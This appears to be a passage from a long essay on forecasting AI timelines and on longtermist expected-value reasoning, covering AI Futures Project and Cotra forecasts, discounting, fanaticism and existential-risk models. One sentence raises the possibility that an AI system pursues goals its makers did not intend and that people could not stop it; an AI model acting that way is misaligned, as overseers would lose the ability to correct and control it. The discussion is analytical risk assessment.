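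Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2050 in the original report and 2040 by 2022. One reason for the change was that she had come to think a less capable system would be enough: AI that could automate AI research, because it would speed up everything else.

The tournament organizers put the superforecasters' expectations for prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, which moved the median to about 2090. This was mostly because the superforecasters expected computing prices to fall more slowly and spending to grow more slowly than Cotra did. By 2023, the most expensive training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Cotra's forecast of computing prices was also wrong, but closer than theirs. However, Cotra's spending forecast for 2025 was far above estimates at the time.

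Superforecasters did not believe the model's result. With their own inputs, the model gave about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer when asked directly was 3.75 percent.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecasts most often. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating software work to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

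At first the group's estimates were later than the scenario's. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using it was late 2029. By April 2026 it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

These dates relied on extending a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew how long a task AI must complete before it can replace engineers, and people disagreed about whether the trend would accelerate. In August the three forecasters began to rely more on how much AI speeds up engineers' work, but the dates barely moved.

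The forecast changed sharply in November. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself had caused about 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

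They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Researcher survey | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2061 |
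| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| 2022 | Researcher survey | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | "Advanced AI" | 2060 |
| 2023 | Researcher survey | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Replaces software engineers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Replaces software engineers | Mid-2028 |
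| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Replaces AI researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Replaces AI researchers | 2027 |

The table exaggerates how far opinion has moved because the milestones differ. A company could replace its AI researchers years before machines can do every physical job. But the forecasts within each series have also moved earlier, and those from before 2023 now look much too late.

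The November forecast could also be wrong. It depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range, and the group has not worked out why its earlier model failed. The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the adjusted model gave February 2027. The group overestimated progress in 2025, then underestimated it in 2026. Unlike the older forecasts, this one will be clearly tested within about two years.

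### What a short-term record says about 2100

Accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest, so the results don't support settling the disagreement about AI risk by trusting whoever has forecast best so far.

Forecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But that skill is knowing what people think, and they could all be wrong about AI.

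Waiting would not help much either. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI-caused extinction, a forecaster who gave such an extinction a 0.38 percent probability will have given the actual outcome 99.62 percent, and one who said 3 percent will have given it 97 percent. The outcome would favor the lower estimate by only 99.62 ÷ 97, or about 1.03 to 1. Even if the estimates were 0.12 and 20 percent, 74 years of survival would favor the lower one by only about 1.25 to 1.

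It would take many similar risks to tell which of the two smaller estimates is more accurate. If one forecaster gives each of 100 independent dangers a 3 percent chance and another gives each a 0.38 percent chance, the chance that none of them happens is about 5 percent under the first forecast and 68 percent under the second. A century without any of them would then be fairly strong evidence for the lower estimate. But there aren't 100 dangers comparable to AI, and nobody can wait a century for the result.

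Short-term scores are more useful for judging forecasts of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. They can show whether someone understands how fast AI improves, how much companies spend and how governments react. The tournament has tested only some of this, mostly the speed of AI progress.

### What faster progress does to the risk estimate

Forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, so it is tempting to conclude that their estimates of the risk are too low as well. Whether they are depends on two separate probabilities:

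**risk by 2100 = (chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100) × (chance of catastrophe if it does)**

The recent surprises mainly concern the arrival date. Someone who already gave a 90 percent chance of arrival by 2100 can raise it by at most a ninth, which would raise a 3 percent risk to 3.3 percent. Someone who thought arrival unlikely has more room to raise their estimate. The superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance of AI that could fully substitute for human labor by 2070. They said their estimate of extinction from AI would more than quadruple if such AI, or transformative AI, did arrive by then. That would raise it from 0.38 percent to at least 1.5 percent, about half the specialists' figure.

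This assumes that the chance of catastrophe given arrival stays the same, but an earlier date could raise or lower it. Lifland and colleagues think speed makes catastrophe more likely, because companies are not on track to make such systems safe in time. But researchers can now study real systems that resemble the ones they worry about, which they could not do when the danger was only theoretical, and these systems may help with the safety work.

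Benchmark scores cannot show which of these views is right, because a test of mathematics or reading does not measure whether an AI system would pursue goals its makers did not intend, or whether people could stop it.

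## What uncertainty about the size of the future does to its expected value

An expected value is an average, and larger forecasting errors often raise an average. A forecasting record like this one is therefore not a sufficient reason to count the far future for less, although many people argue that if forecasts go wrong within a few decades, figures for the next million years deserve little weight.

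### Why wider errors can raise an average

Suppose a forecast of 100 is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The outcome is then 10 or 1,000, and the average is 505. If the error is a factor of 100 in either direction, the outcome is 1 or 10,000, and the average is about 5,000. The greater uncertainty raises the expected value about tenfold because the quantity can't fall below zero but can rise far above the forecast.

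If the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed,

**mean = median × exp(s² ÷ 2)**

The outcome has an even chance of exceeding the median. The variance s² is that of the whole forecast error in logarithms, not of one year's shock. The table uses the variances from the earlier random walk with drift, with shocks of 3 percent a year and 100 years of data.

| Horizon (years) | s² | Mean ÷ median | Half the mean comes from outcomes above | Chance of such an outcome |
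|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.01 × median | 46% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.2 × median | 34% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | about 140 | 20,000 × median | 0.08% |

Over a century, uncertainty raises the expected value only 9 percent above the median. Over a millennium, it raises the expected value to about 140 times the median, and half of that expected value comes from outcomes with a combined chance of about 1 in 1,200. If a physical limit prevented any outcome from exceeding 1,000 times the median, the expected value would fall to about 38 times the median.

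The formula starts from a median and assumes it is correct. A figure that already averages over many scenarios, such as Greaves and MacAskill's 10^24 future lives, should not be raised again for uncertainty. If past forecasts were biased, the median should be adjusted. Population projections 30 years ahead were about 6 percent too high on average, which is a reason to lower the median slightly, but by far less than 140-fold.

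If a reader already guessed a smaller number, a less reliable estimate leaves them with a lower expected value. Suppose the reader's guess is 10^11 future lives, with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and they then see an estimate of 10^24. The standard rule weights each figure by the inverse of its variance. If the estimate is as precise as the guess, the median moves halfway, to 10^17.5, and the expected number is about 6 × 10^19. If the estimate's standard deviation is four powers of ten, the median is only 10^13.6 and the expected number is about 2 × 10^17, roughly 300 times lower.

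Even if the estimate were worthless, this reader would still expect 4 × 10^15 lives, because the original guess was itself uncertain. The result depends heavily on that guess, which cannot be derived from any forecasting record.

### The same effect in discounting

Economists found a similar effect when valuing costs and benefits centuries ahead. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $50,000 today. But the right rate depends on future growth and returns on investment, which nobody knows.

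Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that the planner should average the discount factors, meaning the present values of a future dollar under each possible rate, rather than the rates themselves. The table assumes that the rate will be either 1 or 5 percent forever, with equal probability, and that interest compounds continuously.

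| Years ahead | $1 million at the average rate, 3% | Average of its values at 1% and 5% | Single rate that gives the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $741,000 | $756,000 | 2.8% |
| 100 | $49,800 | $187,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $2,480 | $67,700 | 1.3% |
| 400 | $6 | $9,160 | 1.2% |

At a 5 percent discount rate, $1 million received 400 years from now is worth less than a cent today, so nearly all of the average present value comes from the scenario with a 1 percent rate. The effective discount rate keeps falling toward the lowest possible rate as the horizon lengthens.

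This effect depends on the differences between scenarios lasting. If interest rates soon returned to a known average, the uncertainty about them would add little. Weitzman replies that the average is itself uncertain, and that an error in estimating it never fades. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, used two centuries of US interest rates to estimate the size of the effect. When they treated the rate as a random walk starting at 4 percent, they found that the effective rate fell to 2 percent after 100 years, 1 percent after 200 and 0.5 percent after 300. Compared with a constant 4 percent rate, this made a benefit 400 years away more than 40,000 times as valuable and almost doubled the estimated benefits of limiting climate change.

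One objection is that the conclusion reverses if the planner averages future values instead of present ones. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and $148 at 5 percent, for an average of about $76, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3 percent. With this method, the effective rate rises with the horizon toward the highest possible rate. Economists call the conflict between the two methods the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Freeman (2010) sides with Weitzman and proves that averaging future values can lead a planner to reject projects that would make people better off on average, because it does not account for people's wish to spread consumption evenly over time.

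Longtermists usually give future lives full weight, but the risk of extinction acts much like a discount rate, because it reduces the chance that people in a given century will exist. If the risk is one in six every century, humanity completes five more centuries on average. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk is instead only 1 in 10,000, the expected number rises to about 105 centuries (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 9,999). A calculation based on the average risk would still give about five centuries, because that average barely changes.

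### A small chance of a vast future

The same arithmetic applies to estimates of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if the main estimate is 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by about 100.

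An example with three scenarios shows how unevenly they can contribute to the expected total. The first figure is roughly the number of people who would be born from now on if fertility stayed at 1.75 children per woman forever. The others come from Newberry, who imagines a very sceptical reader giving settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance.

| Scenario | Future lives | Probability | Contribution to expected lives |
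|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility stays low and humanity dwindles | 2.4 × 10^10 | 90% | 2 × 10^10 |
| A million years on Earth | 10^14 | 9.99% | 10^13 |
| Settlement of the Solar System | 10^27 | 0.01% | 10^23 |

The expected number is 10^23, and the least likely scenario accounts for all but one part in ten billion of it. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected lives |
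|---|---|
| Swap the probabilities of the first two scenarios | 10^23 |
| Cut the chance of settlement to one in a million | 10^21 |
| Rule out settlement completely | 10^13 |
| Add a one-in-a-trillion chance that digital minds fill the Milky Way (10^45 lives) | 10^33 |

Newberry's total for the sceptical reader is 10^28, but the printed inputs multiply to about 10^23. As with Bostrom's mistake, this 100,000-fold error doesn't change the conclusion that the future is vast.

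In some comparisons, a very small probability of a very large future is enough to change the result. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, finding the remaining large asteroids does more good per dollar than bednets if the future holds more than about 8 × 10^16 expected lives. Settlement of the Solar System alone would provide that many expected lives if its probability were greater than about 1 in 12 billion.

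Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement or digital minds near zero, since no known scientific obstacle rules either out. They ask how surprised a reader would be to learn that civilization had spread across many solar systems, compared with winning the lottery. This is a fair challenge to anyone sure that settlement will never happen, but it doesn't give a probability of settlement, because lottery odds come from counting the possible tickets and there is nothing similar to count here. Newberry acknowledges that there is less evidence for larger scenarios.

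The largest scenario dominates the expected value only if probability falls more slowly than size rises. The doomsday argument, which Newberry discusses, gives a reason to think it falls just as fast. Suppose you are equally likely to be anywhere in the order of everyone who will ever be born. Then there is a 1 in 10 chance that you are in the first tenth, and in general a 1 in k chance that the total will be more than k times the number born so far. About 10^11 people have been born, so the chance that the total will exceed 10^27 is about 1 in 10^16. Each tenfold increase in size is ten times less likely, so each tenfold range of sizes contributes equally to the expected total. If the total cannot exceed 10^27, the expected total is only about 4 × 10^12.

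Newberry replies that philosophers dispute the argument, and that it only sets a starting probability, which evidence about space travel can change. A rival assumption, that you are more likely to exist if more people do, cancels it exactly. Newberry also notes that the argument implies an infinite average. This reply is weaker, because the average is infinite only if the number of future lives has no ceiling. With a ceiling of 10^54 lives, the largest figure Newberry gives, the average would be about 10^13 lives.

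### Why the record constrains the middle and not the tail

Evidence on fertility and growth mainly affects the probabilities of the first two scenarios. Data on completed family size can shift a lot of probability from a million years on Earth to a dwindling population, but the swap in the table shows that this leaves the expected number of lives unchanged. The evidence also indirectly affects the probability of settlement. If half of all futures were too poor to attempt settlement, that probability would halve, and so would the expected number of lives. Reducing the expected number from 10^23 to 10^13 would require cutting the probability of settlement by a factor of ten billion.

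No forecasting record could measure a probability that small. If forecasters had tested 50 independent century-long forecasts and never seen an outcome far outside the expected range, that would be good evidence that such outcomes have a probability below about 6 percent. It could not distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Good evidence for a probability below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such tests. None exist, and Tarsney's paper *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* notes that nobody has assembled a data set of forecasts with horizons longer than a century.

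The known failures also count against confidence in either direction. Kahn and Wiener were right about half as often as they expected, which is a reason not to be certain that humanity will or won't settle other planets.

The better evidence about space settlement concerns what it would require, which is cheap launches, self-sustaining habitats, and people willing to live off Earth. Engineers can test some of these within decades, and each success or failure might change the probability of settlement by a factor of about ten.

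### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that tiny probabilities of enormous value should often decide what we do. More precisely, they hold that for any guaranteed gain and any chance of winning, however small, there is a prize large enough to make the gamble better.

Harris's *Summary*, a digest of the main defense of this view, describes a donor with £1,500. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life with the money. Another hopes to create computer simulations of brains in which valuable life could continue indefinitely, but admits this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic chooses the second charity if the possible benefit is large enough.

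Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, someone offers you ten times as many years of happy life in exchange for multiplying your chance of getting them by 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After ten trades, you have a 99 percent chance of ten billion years. After 50,000, your chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10^21.

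Beckstead and Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that there are only three ways to respond. You can keep trading, which they call recklessness. You can refuse one of the trades, turning down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning, which they call timidity. Or you can approve of every trade but reject the overall result, so your preferences are not transitive: you prefer B to A and C to B, but not C to A.

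Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that recklessness is the least bad choice. Anyone who holds another view has to turn down attractive trades, and either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or treat absurdly small differences in probability as decisive. Their choices today can also depend on events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, and reply in part that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences too.

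Fanaticism has its own consistency problem, which *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) illustrates with the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite. Someone who maximizes expected value without limit will therefore pay to swap any prize they win for a new game, even though a new game minus the fee is worse than the original game.

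### Ignoring small probabilities or capping value

A simple solution is to treat any probability below some threshold, perhaps one in a billion, as zero. But the result then depends on how the spending is divided. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is well above the threshold. If the same money came from ten million donations of $100, each would lower the risk by 1 in 10^12, so under this rule every donor should ignore the effect. The result also depends on which probability is compared with the threshold. The chance that the $1 billion prevents a catastrophe and that humanity then settles the Solar System is 1 in 100,000 × 1 in 10,000, or one in a billion, which is exactly at the threshold.

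Another response is to let value level off as the number of lives grows. Suppose N future lives are worth N ÷ (N + 10^15), which never exceeds 1. In the three-scenario example, a million years on Earth would then account for about 99 percent of the expected value and settlement for about 1 percent. Replacing 10^15 with 10^30 would make settlement dominate again, so the choice of this constant largely determines the result.

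Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, finds a further problem. If the value of an outcome is the sum of how well each person's life goes, a limit of this kind can imply that we should take gambles that are better for no one and worse for some. If the limit applies to all lives ever lived, the value of saving one more also depends on how many good lives there have already been, so a donor might need to know how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt.

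Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* still looks for a moderate theory, arguing that it is a mistake to take actions that will almost certainly fail when a reliable alternative exists. Tarsney's middle position is that reason permits a range of attitudes toward long shots but rules out the most extreme ones on both sides.

Tarsney also argues that the choice between these theories matters less in practice than it seems. People are very uncertain about value they can't affect, such as how well the lives of past humans and animals went. Because of this uncertainty, the long shot can offer better odds than the sure option of a total above any given level, and then even someone who follows a cautious theory should choose it. This holds roughly when the long shot's chance of success is greater than the number of lives the sure option saves divided by the spread of the uncertainty.

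If the spread is a billion lives, a donor who could save one life with $4,000 of bednets needs the alternative to have at least a one-in-a-billion chance of success. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $4,000 of AI safety work falls short, with a chance of about 1 in 25 billion. Tarsney thinks that the true spread is much larger once animals count, and that reducing existential risk probably meets the threshold. But success here means both preventing a catastrophe and then getting the vast future, so the calculation still depends on the untested probability.

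### Using a range of probabilities

Someone who can't defend a single probability for settlement could use a range instead, such as zero to 1 in 10,000. With that range, the expected number of lives in the three-scenario example is between 10^13 and 10^23. A common rule is to prefer one option to another only if the first does better at every probability in the range.

| $100 spent on | Lives gained at the bottom of the range | At the top |
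|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 10 | 100 billion |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.000003 | 30,000 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI work beats bednets across the whole range of estimates, but the rule doesn't rank asteroid detection against bednets, and a rule that often can't rank the options is little help to someone deciding how to spend money. A more cautious rule gives extra weight to the low end of the range, which would favor bednets over asteroid detection. Greaves and MacAskill consider both kinds of rule and conclude that neither undermines their case.

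The AI row, however, uses a range for the size of the future but a single figure for what $100 achieves. Greaves and MacAskill have no hard evidence for that figure either. If the figure could be 1,000 times too high, the bottom of the range falls to 0.01 lives, and the rule no longer ranks AI work above bednets.

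## Whether an action today still makes a difference centuries later

The size of the future population matters to a choice between AI safety and bednets only if the choice changes that future. Even knowing for certain that 4 billion people would be alive in 2300 would not show what a donation made this year does for any of them. If the donation doesn't affect the size of the population, a projection could be wrong by billions without misleading the donor.

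Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents humanity's future as a curve showing how much value exists at each moment. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve. An action shifts the curve, and its value is the area between the old curve and the new one.

An action can affect every later year and still change the future's total value only a little. Suppose an action brings all future progress forward by one year. If humanity's end also comes a year earlier, the future loses one year at today's level. If the end date stays the same, humanity swaps a year at today's level for an extra year at the most advanced level. Either way, the change is worth about a year, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion.

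Preventing extinction can make a much larger difference, because the value of every later year would otherwise be zero. The difference is then the entire value of each of those years, so estimates of it are again subject to all the uncertainty about population and growth.

An action makes a lasting difference only if the better state endures once it exists and the worse state would endure if nobody acted. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* treats these as separate requirements. A law that protects a minority for a thousand years adds only 30 years of protection if another government would have passed it 30 years later.

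### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Uncertainty can raise the expected size of the future population because a population can't fall below zero. But an action's effect can be negative, and greater uncertainty about that effect usually pulls its expected value toward zero.

The reason is that a sensible person starts with some idea of what projects usually achieve, called a prior. An estimate for a particular project combines the true effect with some error. If the prior is centered on zero, and both the prior and the error follow normal distributions, then

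**expected effect = estimated effect × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)**

This adjustment is called shrinkage. If the error variance equals the prior variance, the estimate gets a weight of one half, so an estimate of 100 lives saved becomes an expectation of 50. If the error variance is nine times the prior variance, the expectation is 10. Errors grow with the horizon, so estimates of more distant effects get less weight.

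*Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a Rethink Priorities paper by the economist David Bernard, measures how fast predictions lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. Bernard used eight randomized trials of programs in poor countries, including cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya, with results up to 20 years later. For each trial, a statistical model predicted the later results from the early ones. He compared short-range and long-range predictions of the same outcome, since people may choose easier outcomes to predict far ahead.

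The error variance grew by only 0.0009 a year, with effects measured in standard deviations of each outcome. The variance of true effects between programs was 0.054, which Bernard used for the prior. With his unrounded figures, the weight after t years is about 62 ÷ (62 + t). The next table also shows the weights for the fastest steady growth in error that he considered.

| Years ahead | Weight, best estimate | Weight, fastest steady growth in error |
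|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76% | 32% |
| 100 | 38% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |

When each year's effect is weighted less as forecast error grows, a constant effect lasting a million years counts, on the best estimate, for only about as much as 600 years at full weight. Even slowly growing error therefore removes most of the value of an effect that an analyst has simply extended into the far future.

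The table extends a 20-year record by a factor of up to 500. The trials could not establish that the error grows, because the 95 percent interval for the yearly increase, −0.0013 to 0.0031, includes zero. When Bernard let the growth in error speed up or slow down, the weight reached 10 percent after 68 to 13,276 years.

The choice of prior matters even more. Bernard's prior has the same variance in every future year, and it is based on programs that nobody expected to change the course of civilization. If the prior variance grew as fast as the error variance, the weight on the forecast would never fall. Someone who already thinks that a few actions could decide whether humanity survives has such a prior, so shrinkage alone can't refute their view. But they need a reason for that view other than the results of programs like deworming.

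Bernard and the economist Eva Vivalt discussed forecasting the far future in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves and colleagues. Vivalt has also measured how well people predict the results of experiments. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts for 100 projects. The average forecast was a good predictor of the actual effects, but forecasters overestimated them on average. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other people, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

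Shrinkage assumes that errors average zero, so overestimation calls for a further correction. Bernard's statistical model had instead slightly underestimated the benefits. He could remove that bias because the true results were available, but nobody can do the same for effects a thousand years away.

### Lasting effects in the historical record

Persistence studies compare places that an event affected long ago, sometimes centuries ago, with places it did not affect, to see whether they still differ.

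In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) points out that large shocks often have surprisingly little lasting effect. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas that suffered most and least.

Other studies have found effects lasting centuries. The introduction of the plough may have sharpened the division of work between men and women, and the African slave trade may have permanently reduced trust and income in the regions that lost the most people.

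Economists dispute many of these findings. Neighboring regions share climate, language and history, so, like the forecasts for neighboring countries, they are not independent, and counting them as if they were can make a coincidence look like strong evidence. Researchers who start from a present-day difference and search for its origin will also find the events that had lasting effects and miss those that did not. Thorstad adds that most of the lasting effects came from events whose immediate effects were of comparable importance. The slave trade, for example, was a disaster for millions of people at the time, which was reason enough to oppose it without a thousand-year forecast.

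Lasting effects are also of little use to a planner who can't foresee them. Early farmers could not have known how the plough would affect relations between men and women. Rome's destruction of Carthage shaped later history, but even today it is hard to say whether the result was good or bad. Tarsney remarks in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that accurate, non-trivial predictions more than a century ahead are very hard to find.

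The studies are weaker evidence about extinction. A bombed city can draw on people and money from the rest of the country, but after extinction nobody would be left to rebuild.

A catastrophe that killed only some of humanity is a harder case. The usual argument for concentrating on extinction assumes that the population would recover from anything less. Alexandrie and Eden question that assumption in a chapter they summarize in *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025). They compare the percentage of future lives a catastrophe would prevent with the percentage of present lives it would end. For extinction, both are 100 percent. If a pandemic killed 10 percent of people and the population stayed 10 percent smaller forever, both would be 10 percent, and preventing the pandemic would do as much long-run good per present life saved as preventing extinction.

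Only one of three population models clearly implied a recovery after a catastrophe that killed people but left machines and buildings intact. None did if the catastrophe destroyed people, machines and natural resources in equal proportion. If these models are right, longtermists have reason to care about a wider range of disasters.

### Why most actions may have little long-run value

Thorstad uses the persistence studies to argue that longtermism applies to far fewer decisions than its supporters think. He gives three reasons:

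- Large effects may be extremely unlikely. If a project's long-run effect follows a normal distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than 50 is below one in a million.
- Possible benefits and harms tend to cancel. A child whose sight a charity saves might grow up to fight climate change or to become a major polluter.
- People can choose only among the options they have thought of, and few of those are likely to have large, foreseeable long-run benefits.

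The conclusion depends heavily on how an action's possible effects are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, vast effects are so unlikely that they hardly matter. Efforts to prevent extinction don't fit that distribution, because they usually achieve nothing but have a small chance of saving everyone who would ever live.

Thorstad accepts this and offers the search for dangerous asteroids as a case where longtermism may well be right. Since the 1990s, American programs have mapped about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide, for $70 million. Such an asteroid hits Earth about once every 6,000 centuries, and Thorstad cautiously assumes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction. Assuming 10^13 future lives, he puts the cost at about $7 per expected life.

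Thorstad's inputs actually give 10^13 ÷ 6,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1,700 lives, at $42,000 each. Even in this favorable example, the search beats bednets, at $4,000 a life, only if the future holds more than about 10^14 expected lives.

Like the asteroid search, work on AI could have a lasting effect by preventing extinction. But astronomers can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and date old craters, whereas the estimates for AI rest on judgment.

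### A difference that lasts until something erases it

The model in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* fits extinction better than it fits shrinkage. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health program that saves about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research that slightly raises the chance that humanity will exist a thousand years from now.

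If the research succeeds, its benefit lasts until a nullifying event, after which the world is the same as it would have been without the research. This event might be a later catastrophe that destroys humanity anyway, or the rise of another intelligent species that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out.

Suppose such events happen at random at a rate of r per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−r × t), and the average wait is 1 ÷ r years. Let p be the increase in the chance that humanity survives the first thousand years, and let v be the value of each year after that. If humanity stays on Earth at a constant size,

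**expected gain = p × v ÷ r**

This ignores the end of Earth's habitability, which makes little difference if the average wait is much shorter than 500 million years.

Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year and deliberately chooses a very low p. He assumes that all human labor for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that increase, which gives p = 2 × 10^−14. The research then matches the health program's 10,000 years of healthy life when r = 2 × 10^−14 × 6 × 10^9 ÷ 10,000, or 0.000000012 a year. It does better than the program only if nullifying events happen less than about once in 80 million years.

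The answer changes if people settle other stars. This version of the model assumes that settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, so a difference that lasts ten times as long reaches a thousand times as many stars and is worth about 10,000 times as much. Under these assumptions, the research comes out ahead if r is below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years.

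| Nullifying events | Research compared with the health program, Earth only | With space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 0.00001 times as good | 0.0003 times |
| One in 10,000 years | 0.0001 times | 3 times |
| One in 100,000 years | 0.001 times | 33,000 times |
| One in a million years | 0.01 times | 47 million times |
| One in 100 million years | 1.2 times | 450 billion times |

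Ord's estimate of existential risk, one in six per century, is about 0.0018 a year, which is 13 times the break-even rate even with space settlement. If risk stayed that high permanently, the research would fall short of breaking even in both versions of the model.

This test is severe, however, because it uses a low value of p. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI work implies that $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10^8, half a million times as much as Tarsney assumes. With that figure, and if the count starts a century from now, the break-even rate for a humanity that never leaves Earth rises to 0.006 a year, or a 45 percent chance of a nullifying event each century. The result depends as much on the cost-effectiveness estimate as on how long the effect persists.

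Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the rate. He gives space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is at most one event per million years. With these probabilities, the research is at least 47 times as good as the health program. But nearly all of that advantage comes from a scenario with a one in a million chance of happening, and the chance that the grant saves humanity and leads to that scenario is about 2 in 10^20. So the case for longtermism is strong here only if one is willing to act on tiny probabilities of vast value.

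The model also weakens long-run arguments for political and moral reform. A later government can reverse a reform, or might have passed it anyway, so events that nullify its effect should be more frequent. Human extinction is much harder to reverse.

### If the danger never falls

Thorstad notes that even the asteroid search may have no lasting benefit if other existential risks are high. He developed the point in 2022 using a model with constant risk. Suppose every century has the same risk r of extinction, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

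**v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r**

With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth 4v.

If an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v × (1 − r) ÷ r for the later ones, which adds up to v ÷ r. The gain is therefore f × r × v ÷ r, or f × v.

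In this model, if the risk is the same in every century, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is higher, removing the same fraction prevents more catastrophes, but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. A high estimate of permanent existential risk is therefore not a reason to make reducing it the top priority, though people often treat it as one.

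A tenth of a century is still a lot, about a billion lives at ten billion per century, but the astronomical advantage disappears. If total risk is one in six in every century, each saved future is worth six centuries, or 6 × 10^10 lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI work then gains 600,000 lives, at a cost of about $1,700 each. That is a little over twice as good as bednets. If the future holds 10^24 lives, the same work is about 40 trillion times as good as bednets.

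The gain is much larger if the risk falls after this century. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, so removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.02 × 10,000v, or 200v. This is 2,000 times the gain under constant risk.

The danger also has to pass soon. The next table keeps the later risk at 1 in 10,000 but delays the fall.

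| Further centuries at 20 percent risk | Gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200v |
| 5 | 66v |
| 20 | 2.4v |
| 50 | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts 50 more centuries, humanity almost certainly dies out before reaching safety, and the result is the same as with constant risk.

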